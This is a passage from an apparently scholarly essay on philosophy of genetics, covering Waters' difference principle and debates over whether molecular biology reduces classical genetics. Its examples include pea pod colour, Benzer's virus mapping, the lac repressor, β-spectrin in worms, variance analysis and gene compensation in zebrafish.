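In yellow-podded peas, the gene for the chlorophyll-making enzyme is intact and codes for the normal protein. A deletion next to it removes the end of a neighbouring gene. Transcription of the neighbouring gene now runs on into the chlorophyll gene, and the cell joins parts of the two RNAs together. Yellow pods have only about 6 per cent of the normal amount of usable RNA for the enzyme. Feng and colleagues think the faulty transcription causes this shortage, and predict that removing the rest of the neighbouring gene would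 make the pods green again, but they have not yet worked out the mechanism in detail.

Flower position depends on the genetic background in a way that geneticists had not suspected. In one cross, 32 of the 397 plants scored had the genotype for bunched flowers but looked normal. Feng and colleagues propose that plants with this genotype look normal if they also have two recessive alleles of a second gene, which they call Mfa. If the two genes are inherited independently, one plant in sixteen should have both genotypes, or about 25 out of 397, reasonably close to the 32 observed. They know roughly where Mfa lies but not what it is, so at present it is a purely classical gene.

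The same study examined 72 other traits and found the approximate positions of 22 genes known from breeding. The regions averaged 12 million nucleotides in length, so identifying the DNA responsible for each gene difference will take much more work. For Mendel's traits, the programme that Waters described in 1990 is nearly complete, though the insertion near the second pod-shape gene is still only a strong candidate.

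### Do the two concepts pick out the same DNA?

Waters ties classical genes to DNA rather loosely. Two alleles may differ by a single nucleotide in a stretch of thousands that a molecular biologist would call the gene. Baetu (2010), in *The Referential Convergence of Gene Concepts Based on Classical and Molecular Analyses*, thinks Waters' account understates how well the classical and molecular gene concepts match. He argues that if they often referred to different things, geneticists could hardly combine breeding results with DNA sequences as confidently as they do.

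Baetu's case rests on the complementation test, which geneticists had used in some form since 1911. Suppose a breeder crosses two wrinkled peas and all the offspring are round. One parent must have had the mutation at r and the other a mutation in a different gene, such as rb, so each supplied the working allele the other lacked. If both had mutations in the same gene, the offspring would have no working copy and would be wrinkled. Geneticists can test many mutations in pairs this way and sort them into functional units, each occupying a length of chromosome. Baetu therefore says that a classical gene was more than a point at which a difference occurred, well before anyone sequenced DNA.

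The best evidence is Seymour Benzer's work in the 1950s on a virus that infects bacteria. Benzer sorted about 2,400 mutations into two neighbouring units and mapped them finely enough to separate mutations a few nucleotides apart. The units later proved to match two coding sequences almost perfectly. Nobody could do this with flies, because a laboratory can't handle a billion of them as it can with viruses, and the fly's genome is about a thousand times as long. Baetu therefore attributes the poorer match in flies to a shortage of data.

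Marcel Weber drew a different conclusion from a region of the fly's X chromosome called *achaete–scute*, where the units found by breeding did not all correspond to coding sequences. He argued that the word "gene" had referred to different, partly overlapping kinds of thing as methods changed. Baetu replies that three of the units are coding sequences and that the others seem to be DNA that regulates one of those three. If we count regulatory DNA as part of the molecular gene, the mismatch disappears.

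This reply succeeds partly because of how Baetu defines a gene's transcription unit. He includes any DNA that affects the gene's expression, so differences in expression always come from inside the unit. The yellow-podded pea, which Feng and colleagues explained 15 years later, is an awkward case for him. The deleted DNA contains the end of another gene, and nothing so far suggests that it normally regulates chlorophyll production. Its removal seems to matter only because it lets one gene's transcription run into the next.

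But Baetu is right about functional units, and the same pea supports his view. Feng and colleagues crossed yellow-podded plants with plants that had one ruined copy of the chlorophyll gene. If the deletion had damaged some other gene, all the offspring would have had green pods. Of 16 offspring, 10 had yellow pods, and all 10 had inherited the ruined copy. By this test, the deletion counts as a mutation of the chlorophyll gene, although it lies outside that gene. The unit a breeder identifies can therefore match a molecular gene well even when the difference between its alleles lies outside the molecular gene.

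Waters can accept this, because his explanations need only the difference and its effects. The extent of the overlap between the two concepts matters more for Weber's later view that the classical concept is an operational one, which biologists use in experiments to find molecular genes. They located many of the first animal genes to be cloned, including *white*, by starting from positions that breeders had already mapped. Weber's view explains why biologists never gave up the classical concept, and it does little to challenge Waters' account.

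### Gene scepticism

Some philosophers and biologists doubt that there is a molecular gene concept at all. Biologists apply the word "gene" to coding sequences with or without introns or regulatory DNA, and to stretches of DNA that overlap. Kitcher concluded in 1992 that "a gene is whatever a competent biologist chooses to call a gene". Thomas Fogle went further and proposed that biologists drop the word and talk about exons, introns and other well-defined pieces of DNA.

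Waters replies that biologists apply the same idea each time they identify a gene. Once they specify the product and the context, it is usually clear which DNA they mean. He thinks the sceptics were looking for the wrong sort of concept, because they wanted a way to divide DNA into genes once and for all. He agrees that there isn't one, and wrote in 2018 that "the division of DNA sequences into molecular genes is a complicated mess". The mess comes from the variety of products that cells make.

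This answer works for introns and for troponin T. Accepting it means conceding much to the sceptics, because a question such as "How many genes do human beings have?" has no answer until someone says which products to count. The answer also depends heavily on the context, $c$. The troponin T gene yields one protein or another depending on other molecules in the muscle cell, so the DNA determines the sequence only after we have fixed what those molecules do. Eva Neumann-Held therefore redefined the gene as the whole process by which a cell makes a polypeptide, including the molecules that are not DNA. Her definition makes these other causes harder to overlook, but as stated it leaves out genes for RNA that is never translated. It would also be inconvenient for a geneticist who wants to say that a fly inherited a gene from its mother.

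Regulatory DNA is a more serious difficulty. Baxter argues that Waters and Weber accept several gene concepts but treat molecular biology as though it had only one. GenBank, the American public database of DNA sequences, has separate gene entries for regulatory sequences. One of these sequences, ZRS, lies in an intron of the gene *LMBR1* and controls the expression of a different gene, *sonic hedgehog*, in developing limbs. People with certain changes in ZRS have extra fingers or toes. On Waters' definition, ZRS is part of the gene for the uncut *LMBR1* RNA, but researchers study it for its role in limb development.

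Baxter is right that biologists use "gene" in this way, and that Waters' molecular concept doesn't capture it. But she says GenBank counts any sequence as a gene if differences in it are known to affect a trait. That is nearly the classical concept, applied to DNA that biologists can now read. Waters always said that the classical concept covers regulatory regions, so the example fits his view that biologists have kept both concepts. It also suggests that they use the older one more often than he allowed.

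## Explaining inheritance and investigating organisms: Waters' later position

Weber's suggestion that biologists used the classical gene concept to find molecular genes is close to a view that Waters reached in a different way. In 1990 Waters thought molecular biology was reducing classical genetics, but by 2008 he had come to reject both sides of the reduction debate.

### What both sides took for granted

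An early sign of the change is Waters' grant from the US National Science Foundation, probably awarded in about 1994, judging by its number. The summary on Grantome describes a study of how the "molecularization" of genetics advanced biologists' "explanatory and investigative practices". In his later papers, he treated explanation and investigation separately.

In 2008 Waters objected to two assumptions that reductionists and antireductionists shared. The first is that biology is organised in layers, like a layer cake. The two camps disagree about whether the lower layers explain the upper ones, but both accept that the layers exist. The second is that theory organises research, so that a science is productive if its theory has identified the fundamental things on which everything else in its subject depends.

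Waters thinks new methods did more than a better theory to transform biology after the discovery of the structure of DNA. Biologists could use these methods to study almost any process in an organism, including many that no theory about genes explains. This conflicts with the view that theory organises research, which implies that the discovery transformed biology by giving it a better theory.

Waters' later position keeps much of his earlier one. He did not withdraw his criticisms of Rosenberg and Kitcher, and he still gives theory a role, because he says that geneticists could change their methods only after they had recast the basic theory of classical genetics. His account therefore still includes the link between gene differences and DNA differences that he defended in 1990, but he no longer thinks that explaining one theory by another was the main achievement.

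### Explanatory and investigative reasoning

Explanatory reasoning accounts for what scientists already know about, while investigative reasoning guides experiments on what they do not yet understand. The same piece of theory can serve both purposes. Linkage explains why only 10.7 per cent of the flies in Bridges' testcross were recombinants. A geneticist could also cross flies carrying a new mutation with flies carrying purple and vestigial, count the recombinants in the same way, and learn where on the chromosome the new gene lies. In that cross, the geneticist assumes the rules of inheritance and uses them for measurement.

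Waters (2004) argues in *What was classical genetics?* that by the later 1920s Morgan's school no longer organised its research around explaining inheritance patterns. Its members were using genetics to study other things, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists mutation, development, behaviour and evolution among them.

Hermann Muller's work on X-rays is a good example. In the 1920s Muller, a former student of Morgan's, wanted to know whether radiation causes mutations. Many mutations kill the fly before anyone can observe their effects, so he needed a way to count deaths. He bred females in which one X chromosome had a recessive lethal allele, the Bar mutation as a label, and a rearrangement that suppressed crossing over. He mated them with irradiated males and picked out the Bar-eyed daughters, each of which had the labelled X from her mother and an irradiated X from her father.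 Half of each daughter's sons would inherit the labelled X and die, and the other half would inherit the irradiated X and live unless the X-rays had produced a new lethal mutation on it. If a bottle of her offspring contained no males, Muller knew that there was a new mutation. He reported in 1927 that heavy doses raised the mutation rate about 150-fold.

Muller relied on patterns of inheritance that Morgan's group had already explained, and was not trying to explain one himself. What he learned about radiation does not follow from those patterns. He was also looking for a theory, since he hoped that mutations would reveal what genes are, so investigation in this period did have theoretical aims. But the theory he hoped to find was not the one he was using, which is enough for Waters' point.

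### The genetic approach

Waters calls the main strategy of these investigations the "genetic approach". Vidal and Teira (2020), in *Has Classical Gene Position Been Practically Reduced?*, quote his description of it, which has three steps:

1. Find or make mutants that differ from normal organisms in the process of interest.
2. Analyse the mutants genetically. Crosses show whether a single gene is responsible, where it lies, and whether two similar mutants have changes in the same gene.
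3. Combine the mutations, and compare the new organisms with the ones that have only one mutation each.

The geneticist infers from these comparisons what each gene's failure disturbs. For example, flies that lack both *brown* and *scarlet* have white eyes, unlike flies with only one of the defects. If the two genes acted one after the other in a single unbranched pathway, then once one step had failed completely, a failure at the other should make no further difference, and the double mutant should look like one of the single mutants. A geneticist could therefore conclude, without knowing any chemistry, that the two genes affect separate routes to eye colour.

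All of these comparisons are difference claims. Bridges needed the genetic background to stay the same to explain his crosses, but a geneticist who combines mutations changes the background on purpose, to find out how the effect of one gene depends on another.

### Three experiments on microbes

In the 1950s geneticists began to apply this approach to molecules, although nobody could yet read the sequence of a gene. They worked mostly with the bacterium *E. coli* and the viruses that infect it. Bacteria reproduce without sex, but one bacterium can pass DNA to another by direct contact (conjugation). The recipient then has two copies of some genes for a while. Viruses that infect the same cell can also exchange DNA. Geneticists could therefore carry out something like a cross with millions of organisms at a time.

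Seymour Benzer used this advantage in 1955 to map mutations inside a gene. His mutants of the virus T4 could multiply in one strain of *E. coli*, called B, but not in another, called K. He infected strain B with two different mutants at once, so that they could exchange DNA, and then put samples of their offspring on both strains. Only viruses in which recombination had restored the normal DNA could grow on K. Each exchange that produces a normal virus should also produce one with both mutations, which cannot grow on K, so the rate of recombination is

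$$r = \frac{2N_K}{N_B},$$

where $N_K$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of offspring that grow on K and on B, allowing for dilution. Benzer could detect events as rare as one in a million, because the other viruses simply failed to grow.

Morgan's group had thought that each gene had one function and mutated as a whole, and that crossing over separated it from its neighbours but did not divide it. Benzer's map showed that the units of function, mutation and recombination were different. A region with a single function contained many sites where mutations could occur, and recombination could happen between them. Vidal and Teira, citing Benzer and a later study of yeast, put the smallest unit of recombination at between two and a dozen nucleotides.

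Arthur Pardee, François Jacob and Jacques Monod (1959) used mutants to investigate how *E. coli* controls the enzymes that digest lactose. One kind of mutant, $z^-$, could not make a working version of the main enzyme. Another, $i^-$, made it all the time, even without lactose. Mapping had shown that the two genes were close together. The researchers then used conjugation to combine them, in the absence of lactose or anything like it:

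| Donor's genes | Recipient's genes | What the recipient did |
|---|---|---|
| $z^+ i^+$ | $z^- i^-$ | began making the enzyme within minutes, then stopped after an hour or two |
| $z^- i^-$ | $z^+ i^+$ | made almost no enzyme |

Both crosses produce cells with the same combination of genes, so the genes alone cannot explain why the results differ. Donors pass on almost nothing but DNA, so the rest of the cell comes from the recipient. The researchers inferred that a normal recipient already contains a substance that blocks production of the enzyme. A recipient with $i^-$ lacks this substance, so it makes the enzyme until the incoming $i^+$ gene has supplied enough of the substance to stop production. Production should have continued if $i^-$ cells made their own substitute for lactose, as Monod had earlier supposed. The blocking substance is the repressor, which binds to the operator. Biologists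 knew it through the differences that mutations made for seven years before Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated it in 1966.

Charles Yanofsky and colleagues (1964) compared a gene with its protein directly. They studied *E. coli* mutants with changes in a gene for part of tryptophan synthase, an enzyme that makes the amino acid tryptophan. They mapped the mutations by recombination and, separately, identified which amino acid had changed in each mutant's protein. The mutations lay in the same order on the map as the changed amino acids did in the protein. In two mutants, the same glycine had changed, to arginine in one and to glutamic acid in the other. Crosses between these two could produce bacteria with the glycine restored, so recombination must have taken place within the three nucleotides that specify a single amino acid.

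### An investigative bridge principle

These experiments depended on, and helped to establish, a match between the map that geneticists make from crosses and the DNA molecule. Let $m$ be the position of a mutation on the map and $x$ its position along the DNA, both measured from the same end. For any two mutations on a chromosome, the match says that

$$m_1 < m_2 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x_1 < x_2.$$

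This is called collinearity. It applies to order, not distance, because crossing over is more frequent in some stretches of DNA than in others. Still, if a mutation lies between two others on the map, its DNA must lie between theirs, so a biologist who has the DNA of the neighbours knows where to look.

The Stanford Encyclopedia calls collinearity an "investigative bridge principle". Nagel's bridge principles were premises for deducing one theory's laws from another's. Geneticists instead used collinearity to design experiments and interpret the results. This let them use genetic crosses, which they had understood since the 1910s, to learn about a molecule they could not see.

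The name describes a use, though, more than a special kind of statement. Collinearity connects a classical term with a molecular one, and a reductionist could use it as a premise to deduce why crosses put genes in a line. The encyclopedia is right that geneticists had little interest in that deduction. But the example suggests that the two kinds of bridge are less separate than their names imply, since a connection that helps people find a gene's DNA may also help them explain how the gene behaves.

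### Retooling

From the 1970s, biologists could change genes directly, using enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences to splice pieces together and put them back into living cells. Waters says that geneticists retooled, meaning they kept the genetic approach but carried it out with new methods. Vidal and Teira, citing a 2014 paper of his, call this "reductive retooling".

| What the geneticist does | Classical methods | DNA methods |
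|---|---|---|
| Obtain a difference | search for mutants, or make them with X-rays | disable a chosen gene, or block its expression |
| Locate the gene | count recombinants using visible traits | count recombinants using known differences in DNA, then read the sequence |
| Combine differences | breed double mutants | breed double mutants, or insert and block genes directly |
| Observe the result | examine the organism | examine it with chosen cells or molecules made to glow |

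In 1984, for example, Walter Gehring and colleagues put a working copy of *white* into flies whose own copies were defective, and the flies made pigment. A classical geneticist would have had to cross those flies with red-eyed ones, which would have brought in thousands of other genes. Gehring's group changed little except the piece of DNA they wanted to test.

RNA interference, which researchers first described in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in the 1990s, made this sort of work much faster. A researcher gives the worm double-stranded RNA that matches a chosen gene. The worm's cells then destroy their own RNA from that gene and make much less of its protein. Maine (2008) explains that the method suits worms because the RNA is easy to get into them and rarely affects the wrong gene.

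It also lets biologists do reverse genetics, in which they start with a known gene and look for the difference it makes. Bayliss and Vázquez-Manrique (2011), in *Reverse Genetic Strategies in C. elegans*, describe the traditional route, "forward genetics", as finding a mutant, mapping the mutation and then isolating the gene. Wells, in *Interfering with worms*, reports a reverse genetics study from 2000 in which researchers targeted 2,416 predicted genes on one chromosome by feeding worms bacteria that made the matching RNA. Interfering with 13.9 per cent of the genes they analysed had an observable effect, which increased the number of genes on that chromosome with a known effect more than fivefold. The rest may still do something, since interference does not always work and other genes can compensate for a loss.

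### Why a worm's axons break

In his presidential address, *An Epistemology of Scientific Practice*, Waters (2019) describes an investigation in which the retooled approach led well beyond genetics. Marc Hammarlund, Erik Jorgensen and Michael Bastiani wanted to know what the protein β-spectrin does in the nervous system of *C. elegans*. The worm has one nerve cord along its back and another along its belly. As the embryo develops, axons, the long threads that extend from nerve cells, grow from the belly cord to the back cord. Biologists knew that worms without β-spectrin had defective nervous systems and that the protein was present in the growing tips of axons, so it seemed likely that β-spectrin helped axons grow.

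The researchers disabled the gene for β-spectrin and inserted a gene for a green fluorescent protein so that they could watch the axons under a microscope. To their surprise, the axons grew normally and reached the upper cord. When the researchers watched for longer, they saw the finished axons break, grow back, and break again. The worm evidently could grow axons without β-spectrin but needed it to keep them from breaking.

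Two reasons seemed likely. The embryo gets bigger after the axons have connected, so β-spectrin might help them to lengthen. The embryo also wriggles, so the protein might protect the axons from sudden strain. To decide between these, the researchers used RNA interference to reduce myosin, a protein that muscles need in order to contract. The paralysed worms went on growing, but their axons did not break, even without β-spectrin. The loss of myosin might have protected the axons in some other way, so the researchers also reduced the strain through a different gene and got the same result.

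Stated as a difference claim, the result is that removing β-spectrin breaks axons in worms that move but not in paralysed worms. The conclusion that β-spectrin protects axons against strain goes further, because it describes what the protein does. It depends on several difference claims and on what biologists already knew about growth and muscles.

Waters compares the genes in this work to the tourniquets and scalpels that William Harvey used in the seventeenth century to study the circulation of the blood. Harvey learned about the circulation by interfering with the flow of blood. The worm researchers likewise learned about nerve cells by interfering with genes, rather than learning about the genes themselves. They needed the theory of how DNA specifies proteins to know how to remove β-spectrin, but their hypotheses about growth and strain did not come from that theory, which explains very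 little about axons. They also relied on practical skill, data about existing mutants and knowledge of the worm's anatomy. Waters calls this combination an "investigative matrix".

He chose the case himself, so it cannot show how common such research is. But the large study of worm genes suggests that it is common, and the description probably fits much of modern cell biology. It may not fit every science. Ronai, in *How molecular techniques are developed from natural systems*, agrees that new techniques drive progress in genetics, but contrasts genetics with ecology, which advanced through theory and models.

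### One science that still needs breeding

Vance (1996), in *Heroic Antireductionism and Genetics*, had also appealed to the practice of genetics, but to defend antireductionism. He argues that reductionists have to treat molecular genetics as independent of classical genetics, and that they have never justified this. He adds that several antireductionists needlessly concede this independence by telling a "tale of two sciences". In his view, there is only one science of genetics, and molecular geneticists still depend on breeding experiments.

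Geneticists clearly still use crosses. Grant and colleagues found the *chocolate* gene by crossing flies, and in 2025 Feng and colleagues still needed crosses to settle which genes Mendel had studied. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls Vance's picture "compelling", but adds that it does not support the usual antireductionist image of classical genetics as beyond the reach of molecular biology. Working directly on DNA has also replaced many of the older methods.

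Vance's argument against reduction itself is weaker. Scientists can depend on a method for their evidence without mentioning it in their explanations. Physicists used thermometers to test the kinetic theory of gases, and the theory still explains temperature. Similarly, geneticists located *white* through crosses, but the explanation of white eyes is about a transporter and pigment granules. Someone who believes, as Waters did in 1990, that molecular biology explains classical genetics can accept everything Vance says about methods.

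### Filling in a mechanism sketch

In *Mechanism schemas and the relationship between biological theories*, Baetu thinks Waters' later account makes molecular biology look like merely a set of techniques. He says the account also leaves open how classical and molecular findings fit together and what happens if they conflict.

His own account starts from the idea of a mechanism schema, an outline of how something works with some details missing. Classical genetics supplies such an outline for inheritance, which includes the separation of chromosomes and crossing over but not how genes copy themselves or affect traits. Molecular biologists supplied those details. So far this agrees with Kitcher, who thought that molecular biology answers further questions without improving the classical explanations. But geneticists also have to apply the outline to particular cases by saying which genes and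 alleles are involved, and Baetu argues that molecular evidence often changes the answer.

Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, is Waters' best example. Breeding patterns in families suggested a single dominant allele, but about 5 per cent of the people who inherited it did not fall ill, and severity varied among the rest. Geneticists could only call the allele "partially penetrant", which did little to explain the variation. Biologists later found from the DNA that the gene contains a repeated triplet, CAG. Normal versions have fewer than 27 repeats and disease versions have 36 or more, and longer repeats tend to go with more severe disease. Geneticists had mistaken a series of alleles for a single one. Biologists could correct the classical explanation without knowing how the repeats damage nerve cells.

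Baetu goes too far when he suggests that this eliminates partial penetrance, because some people with 36 to 39 repeats never develop the disease. But he gives cases where the correction matters for treatment. Doctors often confused Marfan, Loeys-Dietz and Ehlers-Danlos syndromes, which have similar symptoms and are all dominant. The mutations turned out to affect different proteins, so a drug that helps with one syndrome may be useless for another.

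These cases are a good answer to Kitcher, since they improve explanations of inheritance itself. They are a weaker objection to Waters. He never reduced molecular biology to techniques, because retooling depends on a molecular theory of the gene, and the worm researchers used that theory at every stage. He can also describe the Huntington's case in his own terms, as one where geneticists had been comparing two values of a gene and then found many more in the DNA. Baetu is right, however, that we could not tell from an account of methods alone which findings to trust when they disagree.

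Baetu denies that any of this is reduction, because geneticists still explain inheritance by the separation and recombination of alleles and do not derive that explanation from chemistry. He is right if reduction means derivation. Waters' standard in 1990 was less formal, and cases in which molecular biology both explains and corrects classical genetics would have strongly supported his view.

### Has the classical position of a gene become dispensable?

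Vidal and Teira accept Waters' focus on scientific practice but think he overlooked a kind of reduction within it. They say his favourite examples come from outside genetics proper, where there is little to reduce. When geneticists explain differences in traits, they sometimes stop using older concepts.

They call this "practical reduction". A technique that uses the concepts of an older approach is practically reduced if scientists prefer a technique that uses only newer concepts, and both can meet the scientists' shared standard for success. In this case, the standard is a statistical link between a place in the genome and a trait, together with an account of the mechanism. Vidal and Teira find support for this standard in OMIM, a database of human genes whose editors put entries with both kinds of evidence in the top category.

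Their test case is the position of a gene. For a classical geneticist, this was a band on a chromosome or a place on a map made from visible traits. For a molecular geneticist, it is the number of a nucleotide in a reference sequence, which researchers assemble from the DNA of several individuals. The two do not correspond exactly, but biologists used them together for decades, as they did in finding the DNA of *white*. Then came molecular markers, which are known places where the DNA varies between individuals. In 1988 Andrew Paterson and colleagues used them to find regions of tomato DNA that affect traits of the plant. With enough markers, geneticists no longer needed to look at bands or follow visible traits such as purple eyes. Vidal and Teira conclude that classical position is dispensable, and that it was only ever an aid to research, with no causal role in producing traits. They add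 that genes inserted at random places in the genome often work. (Bar is an exception, as they acknowledge, because its effect depends on how the repeated regions are arranged.)

Vidal and Teira report in their notes two objections that Waters gave them. The first is that geneticists still make maps by counting recombinants, and only the data have changed. The second is that position had a central role in explaining how traits recombine. They reply that the new data are entirely molecular, and that recombination depends only on how far apart genes are, which is different from a gene's position affecting a trait.

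Waters has the stronger argument here. Bridges explained the rarity of his recombinant flies by the distance between purple and vestigial, and explaining such results was the classical theory's main task. If relative position counts, it was causally important from the start. Geneticists also rely on it when they use a molecular marker, because a marker is informative only if it tends to be inherited with the gene. They no longer need chromosome bands or visible traits for this purpose, but they still need the classical idea that nearby genes are usually inherited together.

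The definition is also too generous. Engineers gave up slide rules, which work by logarithms, when electronic calculators gave the same answers faster, and nobody would say that this reduced logarithms to electronics. Vidal and Teira deliberately leave open why scientists prefer a new technique, so a lower price could be enough. Few cases fully meet their standard, either. Geneticists linked a region of pig chromosome 4 to fatness in 1994, and some 20 papers later they had still not found the mutation responsible.

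## What gene differences leave unexplained

Geneticists have used gene differences to investigate almost every process in an organism, but explanations that rest on the difference principle alone have a scope that Waters himself calls "extremely narrow". The principle holds only because it is restricted to comparing organisms in one population against one background. It implies nothing about other populations or about a single organism taken alone.

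### Causes that actually vary

Any effect has many necessary causes. John Stuart Mill asked what, apart from our interests, could justify calling one of them the cause and the rest background conditions. In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) tried to answer this question by asking what causes differences within a population instead of what causes single events.

Waters later illustrated the idea of an actual difference maker with three nearly identical Toyota Corollas travelling at different speeds along a flat road. A car's speed depends partly on its gear, its brakes and the slope of the road, but these are the same for all three cars. Only the position of the accelerator differs, so it is the actual difference maker.

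A factor $X$ is an actual difference maker for an outcome $Y$ in a population if $X$ causes $Y$, both vary in that population, and the variation in $X$ accounts for at least some of the variation in $Y$. Waters' test, as described in *Explaining Individual Differences* (Ward, 2023), is to give one member of the population another member's value of $X$ and see whether $Y$ changes. If the driver of the slowest Corolla presses the pedal as far as the next driver does, the car speeds up. Giving that car the same slope as another car changes nothing, since the road is flat everywhere.

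Waters uses this to explain what is special about DNA. In a bacterium, the same kinds of enzyme build all the RNA molecules, so the RNA sequences differ because of the DNA and not the enzymes. In animals and plants, the molecules that splice RNA also vary, so DNA is only part of the explanation.

If the three drivers pressed their pedals equally on a hilly road, the slope would be the actual difference maker. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, concludes that whoever chooses the population partly chooses the cause. A fly's eye colour would change if it lacked some necessary protein, but every fly in the experimental stock had that protein, so only the allele counts as an actual difference maker. Waters had already argued that choosing a population merely specifies the effect to be explained. Northcott answers that it also limits which values of the causes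 we consider, and he seems to be right. This is a problem for Waters' claim that the special status of genes does not depend on our interests. It matters much less for his reading of classical genetics, because a breeder working with a stock of flies already has a population.

Ward raises a different problem: something can help explain variation without varying itself. In 2015 people disagreed about a photograph of a dress, which some saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. Everyone was looking at the same picture, so its colours were not an actual difference maker. But when experimenters shifted those colours away from the range of natural daylight, the disagreement almost vanished. Ward therefore counts something as a cause of variation if someone could reduce the variation by changing it.

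Beadle and Tatum's mould fits her proposal well. The mutant and normal strains were on the same medium, so only the gene was an actual difference maker. Yet adding the missing vitamin to the medium removed the difference in growth, and anyone who wanted to make the mutant grow would need to know that.

### Dividing up variance

Biologists often also ask how much of the variation in a trait is due to genes and how much to the environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), Lewontin argues that answering this question is not an analysis of causes. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks each has laid. But genes and environments are more like a pair in which one man only prepares the mortar and the other builds with it, and we can't tell which of them did more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks.

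The usual way round this is to analyse deviations from the average:

$$Y - \mu = (G - \mu) + (E - \mu) + GE + e$$

Here $Y$ is an individual's value for the trait and $\mu$ is the population mean. $G$ is the mean for everyone with the same genotype, and $E$ is the mean for everyone in the same environment. $GE$ is the interaction, the part of the deviation not explained by adding the two effects, and $e$ is whatever remains. Every term is in units of the trait, so a small environmental term may mean that the environment hardly varied, or that it varied a lot but the organisms were insensitive to it.

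A small invented case shows what can go wrong. Two genotypes of a plant grow to these heights:

| | Cool | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Genotype 2 | 10 | 2 |

With equal numbers of plants in each of the four groups, the mean height is 8 and the variance is 12. Genotype, temperature and their interaction account for 4 each. Keeping all the plants at one temperature can lower or raise the variance, even though each genotype's response to temperature is unchanged. The variance falls to 0 if all the plants are cool, but rises to 16, all of it genetic, if they are all warm.

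Lewontin calls such an analysis "local" because its result depends on which genotypes and environments happen to be common. Biologists need the norm of reaction, a table like the one above that gives the trait for every combination of genotype and environment, which is the function $f$ in $P = f(g, b, e)$. The analysis of variance is a reliable guide to causes only if the effects are additive, meaning that the genotypes differ by the same amount in every environment. Lewontin thought people assumed this far too readily. When he plotted the survival of fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures, many of the lines crossed, so the genotype that did best at one temperature was not always the best at another.

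He was arguing against using heritability, the share of a trait's variance associated with genetic differences, to predict whether changing the environment would help people. Even if genetic differences account for all the variance in a population, a new environment may still transform the trait, as happens when inherited disorders of metabolism are treated.

None of this refutes Bridges, who never tried to divide eye colour between genes and environment. Lewontin also accepted that it is worth finding out whether a person's disorder comes from a single rare allele or from many genes of small effect, which is closer to what Morgan's group did. But a difference claim is just as local as an analysis of variance, because it compares two entries in the norm of reaction and doesn't establish what the others are.

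### When either of two genes is enough

Suppose a plant makes a pigment if either of two genes, $A$ and $B$, is working. With 1 for a working gene and 0 for a failed one, the pigment is

$$T = 1 - (1 - A)(1 - B).$$

| $A$ | $B$ | Pigment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either of two genes is enough to produce a plant's pigment, disabling one at a time in normal plants makes no difference, but disabling both abolishes the pigment. Measuring each gene's contribution by the effect of losing it would therefore give a total of 0, although the genes together are responsible for all the pigment. For a trait that needs both genes, such as the red pigment that depends on *white* and *brown*, the same method gives each gene a contribution of 1, meaning all the pigment, so the total is 2, twice the pigment there is.

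Whether $A$ makes a difference depends on the stock. In plants without a working $B$, losing $A$ removes all pigment, and a breeder would map $A$ as an ordinary colour gene. Breeders can also discover the pair by crossing plants that have one working copy of each gene. If both defects are recessive and the genes are on different chromosomes, one offspring in sixteen should have no pigment.

Even all four rows of the table wouldn't show what each gene does. Both genes might make the pigment all the time, with either one supplying enough, or $A$ might make all of it while $B$ stays inactive unless $A$ fails. Both possibilities give the same table, so a biologist would have to look inside the cells to decide between them.

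### A missing gene in zebrafish

Something like the second possibility happens in zebrafish. The gene *egfl7*, which has a role in how blood vessels develop, codes for a protein that the cells lining the vessels secrete. Researchers can remove the protein by mutating the gene. They can also leave the gene alone and do a knockdown, injecting the embryo with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that binds to the gene's RNA and interferes with making the protein.

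Biologists had noticed that the two methods often gave different results. *Genotype to Phenotype* describes how Andrea Rossi and colleagues compared them for *egfl7*, using mutants they had made with enzymes that cut DNA at a chosen place. The mutants had no obvious defects, while embryos knocked down with a morpholino had severely malformed blood vessels. The mutants were also less sensitive to the morpholino than normal fish, which they should not have been if it had caused the malformations simply by poisoning the embryos or affecting other genes.

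The researchers found a better explanation in the activity of other genes. The mutants, but not the knockdown embryos, had increased transcription of genes for emilins, proteins that also belong to the material around cells. The emilins probably made up for the missing protein. According to *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model*, the breakdown of faulty RNA from the mutated gene triggers such compensation. Knockdown embryos have no mutated gene and so no such RNA. The same paper mentions a similar case in muscle, where fish with a mutation in one actin gene have only mild defects because they increase the activity of a related one.

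El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, trace the first report of compensation for a lost gene to work on yeast in 1969, though they add that its mechanisms were still poorly understood when they wrote. Compensation doesn't explain every mismatch between mutants and knockdowns. Fish with a mutated *klf2a* gene have normal hearts and vessels, unlike knockdown embryos, and *klf2a sh317 Mutant Zebrafish Do Not Recapitulate Morpholino-Induced Vascular and Haematopoietic Phenotypes* treats it as a serious possibility that the morpholino used for the knockdown was to blame. Blood flow affects the activity of *klf2a*, so anything that weakens the heart could look like an effect of the gene.

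Fish also do not always use a substitute gene when they have one. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* describes two related muscle genes, *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*. Fish without *smyd1b* have diseased muscles. Researchers could correct this by raising the activity of *smyd1a*, but the fish do not raise it themselves.

Even for *egfl7*, the masking depends on the trait examined. *Epidermal growth factor-like domain 7 drives brain lymphatic endothelial cell development* reports another mutant with apparently normal blood vessels. But in its brain, cells related to those that line lymph vessels failed to form their usual loops.

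Mutating *egfl7* makes no visible difference to the blood vessels of these fish, but it would be wrong to conclude that the protein normally does nothing there. The case also makes it less clear what holding the genetic background constant means. The emilin genes have the same DNA in mutant and normal fish, so the background is constant in the sense that mattered to Bridges, but the mutation has changed their activity. A breeder can ignore this change when predicting how the offspring will look, but a biologist has to account for it to find out what the protein does.

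### The limits Waters sets

In his presidential address, Waters argues against "gene fundamentalism", the view that genes direct the development and working of organisms, by listing many things that genes do not explain. A molecular gene explains why an RNA or a polypeptide has its particular sequence, but not why the cell makes that product at a particular time, in a particular tissue or under a particular stress. Only a few genes are active at any moment, and which ones depends on other stretches of DNA and on many other molecules. Cells also regulate how long RNA lasts, so the gene's sequence doesn't determine how much of the product there will be either.

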